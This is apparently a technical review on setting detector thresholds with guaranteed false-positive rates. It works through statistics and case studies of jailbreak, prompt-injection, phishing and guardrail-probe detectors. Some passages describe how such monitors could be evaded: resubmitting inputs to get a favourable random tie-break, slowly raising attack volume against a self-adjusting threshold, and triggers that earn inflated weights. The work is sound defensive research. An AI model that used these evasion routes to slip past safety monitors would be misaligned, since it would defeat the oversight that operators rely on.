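If the samples are independent and no scores tie, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution over the draw of the clean set. From this distribution we can calculate how often the rate exceeds a given target, and the table gives the results for a target of 5%.

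| Clean samples (n) | Clean scores above the threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Rate that one clean set in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 200 | 9 | 45% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 48% | 6.2% |

Collecting more clean samples limits how far the false-positive rate exceeds the company's target, but doesn't make exceeding it less likely. The rule puts the average rate almost exactly at the target, so close to half of all clean sets give a higher rate.

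The size of the error depends on nα, the number of clean scores the company expects above the threshold. According to *Beyond Validity* (2026), the typical relative error is about 1/√(nα). With 100 samples and a 5% target, nα is 5 and the error is about 45% of the target. With 1,000 samples and a 0.1% target, nα is 1 and the error is as large as the target. Bates and colleagues warn that even with 1,600 samples, a 1% target can produce a false-positive rate above 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the chance of that is about 3%.

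Yi and colleagues set their threshold at the plain 95th percentile of scores from 100 harmless prompts, which leaves five scores above it. By the same distribution, the true false-positive rate then has a 62% chance of exceeding 5%, and in 90% of clean sets it is between 2.6% and 10.2%. The 8% they measured on one model is within that range.

A small test won't reliably reveal a bad threshold either. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that chance affects both the clean set and the test set. If a company's true false-positive rate is 8%, it has an 18% chance of seeing five or fewer false alarms among 100 new clean samples and concluding that it has met its 5% target.

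### The single-set guarantee

To get the single-set guarantee, the company has to choose a higher rank. Tong and colleagues give a method for finding the lowest rank that is high enough. They designed it for classifiers trained on examples of both classes, but the threshold depends on only one of the classes, so it suits a defender who has only clean samples. In the terms used here, the steps are:

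1. Split the clean samples at random into two halves. Use one half to build the score and keep the other as the threshold part, of size n. (With a fixed score, all the samples can go into the threshold part.)
2. For each rank k from 1 to n, compute v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summing over j from k to n. Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from n.
3. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.
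4. Score the threshold part, sort the scores, and use the score of rank k as the threshold.

The sum v(k) is the probability that the threshold is too low, which happens when at least k of the n samples fall below the score that a share α of clean inputs exceed. For the highest rank, k = n, all the samples have to fall below that score, so the sum reduces to the earlier formula, (1 − α)ⁿ.

With 200 samples and a 5% target, for example, v(200) is 0.004%, v(197) is 0.9%, v(196) is 2.6% and v(195) is 6.2%. To keep the failure probability below 5%, the company should choose rank 196, which leaves four clean scores above the threshold. It can choose the rank before scoring any samples.

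Tong and colleagues tested their method on simulated scores from two normal distributions whose means were two standard deviations apart. They made 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 scores, about half of which were clean. The lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean samples had a true false-positive rate below 5% in only about half of the datasets. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of the data, did no better. Their method, with δ = 5%, kept the true rate below 5% in at least 95% of the datasets.

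The method can also repeat the split several times and take a majority vote among the resulting detectors. In simulations, this controlled the false-positive rate and missed fewer attacks, but the proof covers only a single split.

The average guarantee requires only that the samples be exchangeable, but the single-set guarantee requires them to be independent draws from one source. It therefore does not cover messages collected in bunches from a few users, or scores from cross-fitting.

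### A simpler formula that costs detections

Xian and colleagues also aim for the single-set guarantee, but with a formula instead of a sum. They choose the threshold so that the share of clean scores at or below it is

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The square root is a safety margin that shrinks as the clean set grows. If it exceeds α, the formula gives a share above 100%, so they use the highest clean score as the threshold instead.

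The table below compares this formula with the other two rules when the target false-positive rate and the failure probability are both 5%. Each cell gives the number of clean scores above the threshold. The percentage in brackets is the detection rate at the average threshold in the earlier example, where clean and malicious scores are normally distributed with means three standard deviations apart.

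| Clean samples (n) | Average guarantee | Single-set guarantee, exact sum | Single-set guarantee, Xian and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 (91%) | 1 (80%) | 0 (69%) |
| 200 | 9 (91%) | 4 (84%) | 0 (60%) |
| 1,000 | 49 (91%) | 38 (89%) | 7 (72%) |

With the exact sum, the single-set guarantee lowers the detection rate by 11 percentage points at 100 clean samples, but by only two at 1,000. A larger set lets the company choose a rank closer to its target, which lowers the threshold. Under the maximum rule, by contrast, more clean samples led to more missed attacks.

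The formula's margin is much larger than necessary. With 1,000 samples, the company accepts a 5% chance of exceeding its target, but the actual chance is less than one in a trillion. The margin comes from an inequality that limits the sampling error over the whole range of scores at once. Bates and colleagues note that this inequality is tightest in the middle of the distribution and loose at the ends, and the threshold lies at one end. A computer can calculate the exact sum in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use the formula.

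The theorem behind the formula also covers only targets larger than the margin. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean samples by default, which gives a margin of 4.3% for δ = 5%, so the theorem does not cover a 1% target. The exact sum covers this case. If the threshold is the highest of 1,000 scores, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% is about 0.004%, well below the 5% the company allows. If the threshold is the highest of 200 scores, the chance is 13%, which exceeds the company's limit, but the formula does not show this.

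### How many clean samples a target rate requires

If even the highest rank has a v(k) above δ, no rank will do. The company therefore needs at least

n = ln δ / ln(1 − α)

clean samples, rounded up. For a target and failure probability of 5% each, this gives the 59 mentioned earlier. (Tong and colleagues accidentally swap two other examples. A 10% target with δ = 5% takes 29 samples, and a 5% target with δ = 10% takes 45.)

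The table gives the smallest n for several target false-positive rates. Two of them, 0.05% and 0.009%, come from the section on false alarms. The first is the rate for Anthropic's later system, and the second is the rate at which half the flags were right in the million-request example. The last two columns use δ = 5%.

| Target rate | Average guarantee | Single-set guarantee, exact sum | Covered by Xian and colleagues' theorem |
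|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 18,400 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 1.8 million |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 | about 7.4 million |
| 0.009% | about 11,000 | about 33,000 | about 230 million |

The single-set guarantee requires about three times as many samples as the average guarantee. The company in the running example has 200 samples and a 1% target, so it needs 99 more clean samples. If its reviewer can check 20 a day, this would take five days, which seems well worth it for a threshold that may stay in use for months. A target of 0.1% would take about 140 working days, and a target of 0.009% would take more than six years.

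With 299 samples, the threshold is the highest clean score, so a single outlier can push it far too high. The company can leave one clean score above the threshold with 473 samples, or four with 1,000, and still have the same guarantee. In the normal example, the detection rate rises from about 55% with 299 samples to about 65% with 1,000.

Reducing the failure probability δ takes fewer additional clean samples than reducing the target false-positive rate. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises the minimum sample size for a 1% target from 299 to 459, while keeping δ at 5% and cutting the target from 1% to 0.1% raises it about tenfold. The true rate is also unlikely to exceed the target by much. With the highest of 299 clean scores as the threshold, there is a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 1%, but only a 0.2% chance that it exceeds 2%.

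Tong and colleagues say only that their own approach can't work with fewer samples, but Thai and Nguyen prove a limit for a much wider class of methods. Suppose a threshold produces no false alarms on n clean samples, and a method then gives u as a 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate. If u is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the true rate could be slightly above u and all n samples would still pass more than 5% of the time. The bound is wrong each time that happens, so its confidence level is below 95%. Bounding the rate at 5% therefore again requires at least 59 clean samples. The proof covers every method that uses no randomness and assumes nothing about the distribution.

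A company that can't collect enough samples has to raise α, raise δ or assume more about its scores. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) assume that the features in both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, which removes the minimum sample size. Their example is a lung cancer dataset with only 31 patients in the group that matters most to classify correctly, while the rank method needs 59. A company can make a similar assumption if its clean scores are normal. With 50 samples, a threshold 2.86 standard deviations above the mean then keeps the false-positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This guarantee depends on how well the normal distribution fits the tail, which 50 samples can't confirm.

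Setting a separate threshold for each group quickly increases the number of clean samples needed. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) study engineering models, such as models of air pressure on different parts of an aircraft. They point out that even a large dataset can leave few samples for each region, and an average guarantee then gives little assurance about the one model in use. They therefore change the rank to give a guarantee for a single model, and their rule converges to the usual one as the dataset grows.

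For a classifier with ten classes and a threshold for each, a 5% failure probability per class gives a 40% chance that at least one class exceeds its target false-positive rate. To be 95% confident that all ten rates are below 5%, the company needs a δ of 0.5% for each class. That takes 104 samples per class, or 1,040 in all, which is far more than the 20 per class in the running example.

What the company has to count also depends on where it will use the threshold. Thai and Nguyen wanted a threshold that would work for a kind of product the detector had never seen. They had hundreds of images but only 11 to 15 other kinds of product, and after using some of these for earlier steps, they had three or four left to test the threshold. Even a 20% limit on false alarms requires at least 14, so in all 960 versions of the experiment their method set no threshold and flagged nothing. When they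 counted images instead, it gave usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, but those limited false alarms only for the mix of products already in the data. Likewise, a supplier that wants a threshold for its next customer needs clean samples from at least 59 customers for a 5% limit, no matter how many requests each one sends.

### Testing a published limit of 0.1%

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) set a much lower limit on the false-positive rate than most detection papers do. Their method, SALLIE, detects jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) in text and images. At each of several layers of a language model, it finds the stored examples most similar to the new input and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over the layers to get a score. Azov and colleagues chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while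 flagging at most 0.1% of benign validation samples.

The text set had 14,292 benign samples, so the limit was 14 false alarms. Under the exact sum with δ = 5%, it would have been seven. With 14, there is a 54% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.1%, but the company could be 95% confident that it is below about 0.15%. The sample size is reasonable for such a low target.

The image set had only 1,000 benign samples, about a third of the 2,995 needed, and the threshold allowed one false alarm among them. With one false alarm, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds 0.1% is 74%, and the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.5%. Even with no false alarms, the chance would be 37%.

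These figures assume that everything except the threshold was fixed beforehand. But in their main experiments, Azov and colleagues also used the validation set to choose among 175 combinations of settings for each model and type of input. With more combinations, it is more likely that one does well by luck. Dividing δ by 175 accounts for this and raises the upper bounds to about 0.2% for text and 1.1% for images.

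On new test data, the false-positive rate reached 6% for text with one language model and 10.7% for images with another. Neither chance nor the search can explain rates that high. Even for Gemma-4, where the researchers reused settings chosen on other models and picked only the threshold, the detector flagged 2.3% of benign text. The likely cause is that the validation and test data came from different sources. Most of the benign validation text was exam questions, while the test set had hotel reviews, general instructions and yes-or-no questions. Azov and colleagues say that they used the 0.1% limit to select settings and that the rate in use may differ.

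SALLIE therefore had enough text samples for its target and still missed it by a factor of up to 60. Every guarantee in this section assumes that the clean samples and the live clean traffic come from the same source. The next section covers cases where they don't.

### Choosing the rate after seeing the scores

The exact sum works only if the company chooses its target before it looks at the scores. Suppose it looks first, sees a wide gap below the two highest of its 200 scores, and puts the threshold just below the gap. The rank then depends on the scores in this sample, so v(k) no longer gives the chance of failure.

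Bates and colleagues solve this with bounds that hold for every threshold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the bounds is wrong, so the company can study the scores for as long as it likes and then choose. In the simplest version, if m clean scores lie above the threshold, the bound on the false-positive rate is

1 − [δ × (n/2)/n × (n/2 − 1)/(n − 1) × … ]^(2/n),

with m fractions in the product. If m is 0 there are no fractions, and the bound is 1 − δ^(2/n). For 200 samples and δ = 5%, the bounds are:

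| Clean scores above the threshold | Bound if the company chose the rank in advance | Bound if it chose after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49% | 2.95% |
| 1 | 2.35% | 3.62% |
| 2 | 3.11% | 4.29% |
| 3 | 3.83% | 4.96% |
| 4 | 4.52% | 5.63% |

For a 5% target, the company loses little by looking at the clean scores before it chooses the threshold, since it can still leave three of them above the threshold, rather than four. If the threshold is the highest clean score, the bound doubles. The inequality behind Xian and colleagues' formula also holds for every threshold at once, but its bound at the highest score would be about 10%. Bates and colleagues also compute a version of their bound by simulation, which is usually tighter when many clean scores lie above the threshold.

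They measured how much stronger guarantees reduce detection on real data, though in a slightly different task. Their detector received batches in which 10% of the inputs were outliers, and it chose how many to flag so that at most 20% of the flags would be wrong. On credit card transactions, with 2,000 clean samples and a guarantee that holds only on average, 19% of flags were wrong on average, but about 23% or more were wrong in the worst tenth of trials. The stronger guarantee lowered that 23% to about 20%, but the detection rate fell from 68% to 61%. On a dataset of digits, with about 1,100 clean samples, the detection rate fell from 42% to 10%. A defender who can choose a target in advance should do so, because the exact sum reduces detection less.

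The bounds also account only for the choice of threshold. If the company switches to another detector after looking at the scores, it needs new clean samples or a bound that accounts for trying more than one detector, as with SALLIE.

### Tied scores

The calculations so far assume that no two scores are equal, but many detectors give only a limited set of scores. In one of its text configurations, SALLIE uses three neighbours in each of 17 layers, so every score is a multiple of 1/51. With thousands of clean samples and only 52 possible scores, ties are unavoidable.

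Ties don't weaken the guarantee if the detector flags only scores that exceed the threshold, because they can only lower the false-positive rate. Tong and colleagues prove that v(k), which is the exact chance of failure without ties, is an upper bound on that chance when there are ties.

The guarantee can fail if the detector also flags scores equal to the threshold, as SALLIE does. Suppose 8% of clean inputs get the highest possible score, exactly 1.00. With 100 clean samples and a 5% target, the exact sum selects the second-highest score, which will almost certainly be 1.00. A detector that flags scores of 1.00 or more will then flag 8% of clean inputs. For a detector of this kind, the company should use the next possible score above the one that the rank selects. If the selected score is 30/51, for example, the threshold should be 31/51. (Azov and colleagues counted ties as false alarms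 when they applied their 0.1% limit, so they avoided this mistake.)

Ties can still make a detector useless, since no score can exceed a threshold of 1.00, the maximum. To break the ties, the company could add a tiny random number to every score, clean and live. The calculation is then exact again, and the detector flags some of the inputs that score 1.00. But an attacker whose input was flagged could send it again and hope for a lower number. The company could instead compute the number from the input with a secret key, so that identical inputs get the same result, but an attacker could still try small changes to the input.

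## When live clean traffic differs from the clean set

Statisticians call the rank guarantees distribution-free because they hold for any distribution of clean scores, but the clean set and the live clean traffic must share that distribution. The method in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), a study of factory inspection, requires the scores that set the threshold to be independent draws from the future population of normal products. If a company's clean samples come from a public collection or last year's users, the calculated limits may not apply to its live traffic, however carefully it chooses the rank.

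### Why the guarantees lapse

Suppose the company in the running example classifies photographs of road signs. It collected its 200 clean samples in summer, 180 by day and 20 at night. Night photographs are grainier and score higher, so the only clean photographs above the threshold are night ones. A threshold that flags 1% of summer traffic therefore flags 10% of night photographs. In winter, half of the photographs are taken at night, so the same threshold flags 5% of clean traffic. This produces 100 false alarms a day, but the reviewer can check only 20.

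The samples are no longer exchangeable, because a winter photograph is more likely than one in the clean set to be taken at night, and night photographs tend to score high. The chance that a winter photograph scores above all 200 in the clean set is therefore more than 1 in 201, so the average guarantee fails.

The single-set guarantee fails too. Its formula uses a 99% chance that each clean sample scores below the level that 1% of live clean inputs exceed. In winter, 2% of night photographs exceed that level. Night photographs scoring that high made up only 0.2% of summer traffic, so each summer sample has a 99.8% chance of scoring below it. If the threshold is the highest of 299 summer scores, the chance of exceeding the 1% target in winter is 0.998²⁹⁹, or about 55%, instead of 5%.

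Adding more summer photographs to the clean set doesn't help. It reduces sampling error, so a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate gets closer to the score that 1% of summer photographs exceed, but the false-positive rate on winter photographs converges to 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that shows the same thing. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For the ordinary rank rule, the average false-positive rate is at most

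α + (1/(n + 1)) Σ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the data as they are and their distribution with clean sample i and the new input swapped. If all the clean samples come from the same wrong source, every dᵢ is the same, and averaging over more of them doesn't reduce it. In the road-sign example dᵢ is 0.4, so the bound is about 41%, far above the actual 5%. It is too loose to set a threshold with, and the company couldn't calculate it without knowing both distributions.

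A change of source can also lower the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Fewer refusals benefit users, but if 0.1% was acceptable, the thresholds were higher than necessary and may have let more attacks through.

### Jailbreak detectors set on curated prompts

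Tehabsim and colleagues measured this effect on five jailbreak detectors. Four of them use a language model's internal computations:

- MTK finds the reference prompts nearest to the incoming one at each layer of the model, and looks for unusual patterns in how harmless and malicious ones are mixed.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for the same reference prompts.
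- GradSafe works out how training on the prompt would change the model's parameters, and compares this with the changes for known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden layers.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable each stretch of the prompt's text is. It served as a simple baseline.

They ran each detector with four language models, for 20 combinations in total. For each combination, they set the threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed to a chatbot.

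| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

At the company's 2,000 requests a day, MTK's 27.2% false alarm rate would produce 544 false alarms a day, instead of the 100 expected at 5%. On new Dolly prompts, MTK with Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, so the threshold worked for the source used to set it.

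With only 200 prompts, some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, a measured rate would exceed about 9% only one time in 20. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that, and most of the rates stay above the limit after a correction for multiple comparisons.

They also tested whether 200 prompts were too few by setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples of the same size. MTK then flagged fewer of the other ToxicChat prompts than it had with the Dolly threshold, so the problem was the source of the prompts, not their number. With about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false-positive rate was between 3.2% and 5.4%.

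The Dolly threshold was too low because Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason may be that 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts came from Dolly, so Dolly-like text helped define what counts as normal. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and also exceeded 9% on all four models.

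The results on WildChat were similar, with 19 of the 20 combinations above 5%. Removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference, so a few mislabelled attacks don't explain the excess. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. A company with no traffic of its own yet would therefore do better to set its threshold on prompts from another service's real users than on curated ones.

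The right threshold also gives a less flattering detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold on ToxicChat, its average detection rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. (A later section covers which attacks it missed.)

### Phishing detectors set on older mail

Hakim and colleagues found a larger failure in phishing detection. Privacy rules make it hard for a hospital to collect and label its own legitimate mail, so it may set its threshold on a public collection. To simulate this, they trained three detectors on older phishing emails and legitimate mail from SpamAssassin, a 2002 collection, and set the thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate. On unseen mail from the same collections, the detectors flagged 0.9% to 1.2% of legitimate emails. On DataPhish 2025, a recent collection, the same detectors flagged 20.2% to 22.9%. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate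 emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

Even with the threshold set above the scores of all of the about 400 legitimate validation emails, the best of the three had a false positive rate of 8.9% on new legitimate mail. With that many validation emails, the average rate would have been about 0.25% if the new mail had been exchangeable with them.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure in a text-similarity check on AI agents. The check's threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models, but after the tasks and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's and 35.9% of the other's. On the first model, the stricter threshold had also cut detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

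The phishing detectors still ranked the new mail well, with AUROCs between 0.977 and 0.989. The legitimate mail now scored above the old threshold, but most phishing scored higher still. A defender who looked only at AUROC would have missed the false alarms.

### A score that never uses legitimate mail

Hakim and colleagues' own detector, CyberCane, compares each email only with known phishing. Phishing tends to look similar everywhere, because one campaign reaches many organisations, while legitimate mail varies from one organisation to the next. The score takes three steps:

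1. Convert the email into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Find the three most similar emails in a store of known phishing. Call the highest similarity σ₁ and the average of the three σ̄.
3. Compute 0.65σ₁ + 0.35σ̄. Simple rules, for example about urgent language or shortened links, can raise this score but never lower it.

Legitimate mail affects only the threshold, so using a different legitimate collection would not change any email's score. The table compares CyberCane with the three trained detectors on DataPhish. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the detection rate.

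| Detector | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold above all validation emails |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 22.9% / 98.2% | 13.6% / 94.3% |
| Embedding classifier | 20.2% / 99.7% | 8.9% / 97.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, phishing and legitimate | 22.5% / 100.0% | 10.9% / 97.1% |
| CyberCane | 5.4% / 86.4% | 1.2% / 77.3% |

CyberCane reduces the excess but doesn't remove it. A rate of 5.4% would still give the hospital 540 false alarms a day, and the detector misses about one phishing email in seven.

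The threshold also depends on having suitable legitimate mail. CyberCane flagged 1.4% of the new legitimate mail when Hakim and colleagues set the threshold on CEAS, a broad collection from 2008, but 26.9% when they set it on Ling-Spam, the archive of one academic mailing list. A version that scores each 500-character segment of an email and keeps the highest score cut the 26.9% to 9.9%, which is still too high for a 1% target.

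If the hospital can label its own legitimate mail, a trained detector is the better choice. When both the thresholds and the test emails came from DataPhish, the embedding classifier caught 93.6% of phishing at a false-positive rate of 1.6%, while CyberCane caught 87.0% at 1.4%.

A general language model may also be a better choice for a hospital without such mail. Hakim and colleagues simply asked Llama 3.3 70B how likely each email was to be phishing. At a fixed cut-off, it caught 83.7% of phishing emails with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. It took 4.6 seconds per email, compared with 0.2 seconds for CyberCane on a local machine, and they had to send it the text of every email, with personal details removed.

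### Taking clean samples from live traffic

The most direct fix is to draw the clean set from the traffic that the detector will check. For a 1% target, 99 live samples are enough for the average guarantee and 299 for the single-set guarantee, but somebody has to certify that the samples are clean.

A human reviewer can recognise many phishing emails but may not see a backdoor trigger. The company could instead accept samples from sources it trusts, such as photographs its own staff took or requests from long-standing customers. But those samples may still differ from the rest of the live traffic.

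Reviewers can also bias the sample by leaving out requests they can't judge. Suppose these make up 3% of clean traffic and nearly all of them score high. A threshold set to flag 1% of the remaining samples would then flag about 4% of clean traffic. Giving the doubtful cases to a second reviewer is better than dropping them.

Certification needn't take long if attacks are rare. The company could draw 1,000 requests at random from several weeks of live traffic and check only the highest-scoring ones, as Bashari and colleagues suggest. For a 1% target, their theorem covers ten checks, which would take the company's reviewer half a day. Checking all 1,000 would take 50 days.

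### Adjusting the threshold to unlabelled traffic

Some methods skip certification. Hakim and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled incoming mail, treated the lower curve as legitimate, and set the threshold at its 99th percentile. This worked well when they moved between older collections, where in the worst case the best trained detector flagged 1.1% of legitimate mail instead of 58.4%. It worked less well on DataPhish, where the best trained detector still flagged 5.0% and 8.3% with two of the three older collections.

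The method assumes that the scores form two groups. After Hakim and colleagues removed near-copies of the older phishing, roughly 28% of the DataPhish test emails were phishing, so the second group was large. If only one request in 2,000 is malicious, the upper curve will probably fit unusual clean requests instead, which would make the threshold too low.

A second approach adjusts the threshold after every input. It raises the threshold by η(1 − α) after a flag and lowers it by ηα after a pass, where η is a small step size. Adding up the changes over T inputs gives

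share flagged = α + (final threshold − initial threshold)/(ηT).

As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the share of inputs flagged approaches α for any traffic.

But the share of inputs flagged includes attacks. Suppose attacks grow to 5% of traffic and all of them score above the clean inputs. With a 1% target, the threshold rises until the detector flags only 1% of all inputs, so four-fifths of the attacks get through. The flagged share stays on target throughout. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) explains that such a monitor adjusts to any slow change, whatever its cause. The method is therefore a poor choice against an attacker who can gradually increase the volume of attacks.

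### Weighting the clean samples

If the company knows how its traffic has changed, it can keep the old clean set and count some samples more than others. Let r(x) be the density ratio, which is how many times more common inputs like x are in live clean traffic than in the source of the clean set. For a new input x with score s(x), the weighted p-value is

p = [r(x) + Σ r(xᵢ) · 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)}] / [r(x) + Σ r(xᵢ)].

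The sums run over the n clean samples, and 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As before, the detector flags the input if p is at most α. If every ratio is 1, p is the ordinary conformal p-value. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, by Jin and Candès, applied these p-values to outlier detection in 2023. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the formula with the scores reversed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such weights restore the average guarantee when the ratio is known.

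In the road-sign example, daytime photographs fell from 90% to 50% of traffic, so their ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Night photographs rose from 10% to 50%, so theirs is 5. Each night sample therefore counts nine times as much as a daytime one.

This effectively makes the small clean set even smaller. A common rule of thumb, (Σ r)²/Σ r², puts the equivalent number of equally weighted samples at about 72 instead of 200. A new night photograph that scores above every clean sample has a p-value of 5/205, or 2.4%, so with a 1% target the detector can't flag any night photograph. An attacker could evade it by sending only night photographs. The company would need about 495 summer photographs with the same mix before the detector could flag any night photograph.

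The company can count day and night inputs directly. For more complicated changes, it can train a model, such as logistic regression, to distinguish clean-set inputs from unlabelled live ones. If the model gives probability g(x) that x is a live input, the ratio is proportional to g(x)/(1 − g(x)), and the unknown constant cancels out of the p-value. In an example from *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, weighting restored control of the share of flags that are wrong.

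Weighting works only if everything that occurs in live clean traffic also occurs in the clean set's source. If the summer set had come entirely from daytime, the ratio for night photographs would be infinite, and no weighting could show how they score. The company must also estimate the ratio accurately. The proof for known ratios doesn't cover errors in the estimated weights, which *Beyond Validity* notes need a separate analysis. *WATCH* (2025) uses extreme weighted p-values as a warning that the estimated ratio is wrong or that something else has changed.

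Malicious inputs cause a further problem, because the new input's own ratio appears in the numerator of the p-value. Unlabelled live traffic contains attacks, so a flexible model may learn that inputs with a certain trigger occur only in live traffic. Those inputs then get a huge ratio and a p-value close to 1, and the detector lets them through. A company that uses weights should base them on a few broad properties, such as the time of day or the language, and check that it can still flag inputs in every group.

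When traffic drifts for unknown reasons, the company can give recent samples more weight without estimating a ratio. The bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues multiplies each distance dᵢ by its sample's weight, so giving old samples less weight reduces the possible excess but doesn't remove it. This weighting also leaves fewer effective samples for estimating a rare false-alarm rate.

### Running a trial without enforcement

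Before the detector blocks anything, the company can run it on live traffic and only log its flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran a month-long shadow deployment of this kind.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) shows why this is useful even for a simple rule. Its monitor checked a live AI agent for signs of invented content, including repeated boilerplate text. On its first run, it flagged a star-rating field that legitimately appeared in about ten sources. The mistake would have recurred every day, but the developers fixed it the same day, before the monitor could act on its flags. The monitor then ran for 26 days without a flag. If the days were independent, this gives 95% confidence only that false alarms would occur on fewer than about 11% of days.

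A trial needs little labelling because the company knows how many requests it received, and its reviewer only has to check the flagged ones to count the false alarms. The main drawback is that the detector stops no attacks during the trial.

The trial's length depends on how large an error the company wants to notice. Suppose it wants to distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong in either case. It needs about 1,570 clean inputs and should conclude that the rate is too high if the detector flags 23 or more of them. On average, the detector would flag about 16 at a true rate of 1% and about 31 at 2%. The table gives the numbers for other rates.

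| Rate to distinguish from 1% | Clean inputs needed | Flags that indicate the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 5,300 | 66 or more |
| 2% | about 1,570 | 23 or more |
| 5% | 181 | 5 or more |
| 20% | 22 | 2 or more |

The hospital in the phishing example could therefore have discovered a 20% rate with 22 of its own legitimate emails. Lower targets take longer to check, and the company would need about 15,700 clean inputs, or eight days of traffic, to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%.

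These numbers assume that the inputs are independent. If each user sends ten requests and the correlation within a user is 0.3, the earlier formula for grouped samples raises the required sample from 1,570 requests to about 5,800. The company gets 1,570 requests in less than a day, but one day leaves out weekends and differences between weeks, so it would do better to spread the sample over several weeks.

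If the rate is too high, the company also needs to know whether it drew an unlucky clean set or used the wrong source, because more samples from the same source would fix only the first. Ranks can help here too. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the threshold was the fifth highest of 100 clean scores, for a target of 10%. It flagged 14 of 75 new clean cases, or 18.7%. That requires at most four of the 18 highest scores in the combined 175 to come from the original 100. The chance of this would be about 0.17% if all 175 were exchangeable, so a difference between the sources is a much better explanation than luck.

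In either case, the company can remove any attacks from the scores it logged during the trial and set a new threshold from the rest. With 1,570 independent clean inputs, a 1% target and a 5% failure probability, the exact sum allows nine clean scores above the threshold.

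## Checking and resetting the threshold after the model changes

Updating the model can make a threshold wrong, even if users send the same inputs as before. Many detectors calculate their scores from the model's activations, the numbers it computes inside its layers while processing an input. The new version produces different activations for the same input, and therefore a different score, so more or fewer clean inputs may exceed the old threshold.

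Detectors that only query the model, such as STRIP, have the same problem because their scores depend on its predictions. A detector that uses only the text of a prompt doesn't have this problem until someone retrains the detector.

### What updates did to a 1% threshold

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much the false-positive rate changes when a model is updated. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's activations and set each threshold to flag 1% of clean prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates to public models of up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on a second set of prompts as well, for a total of 18 cases. Each result is an average over five versions of the probe and 1,000 random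 splits of the clean prompts into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

In the first phase of the study, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell to half or less in one. The table shows seven of these 18 cases. An instruct model is a base model, which has learned only to continue text, that has been trained further to follow instructions.

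| Update | Phase | False-positive rate after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
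| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
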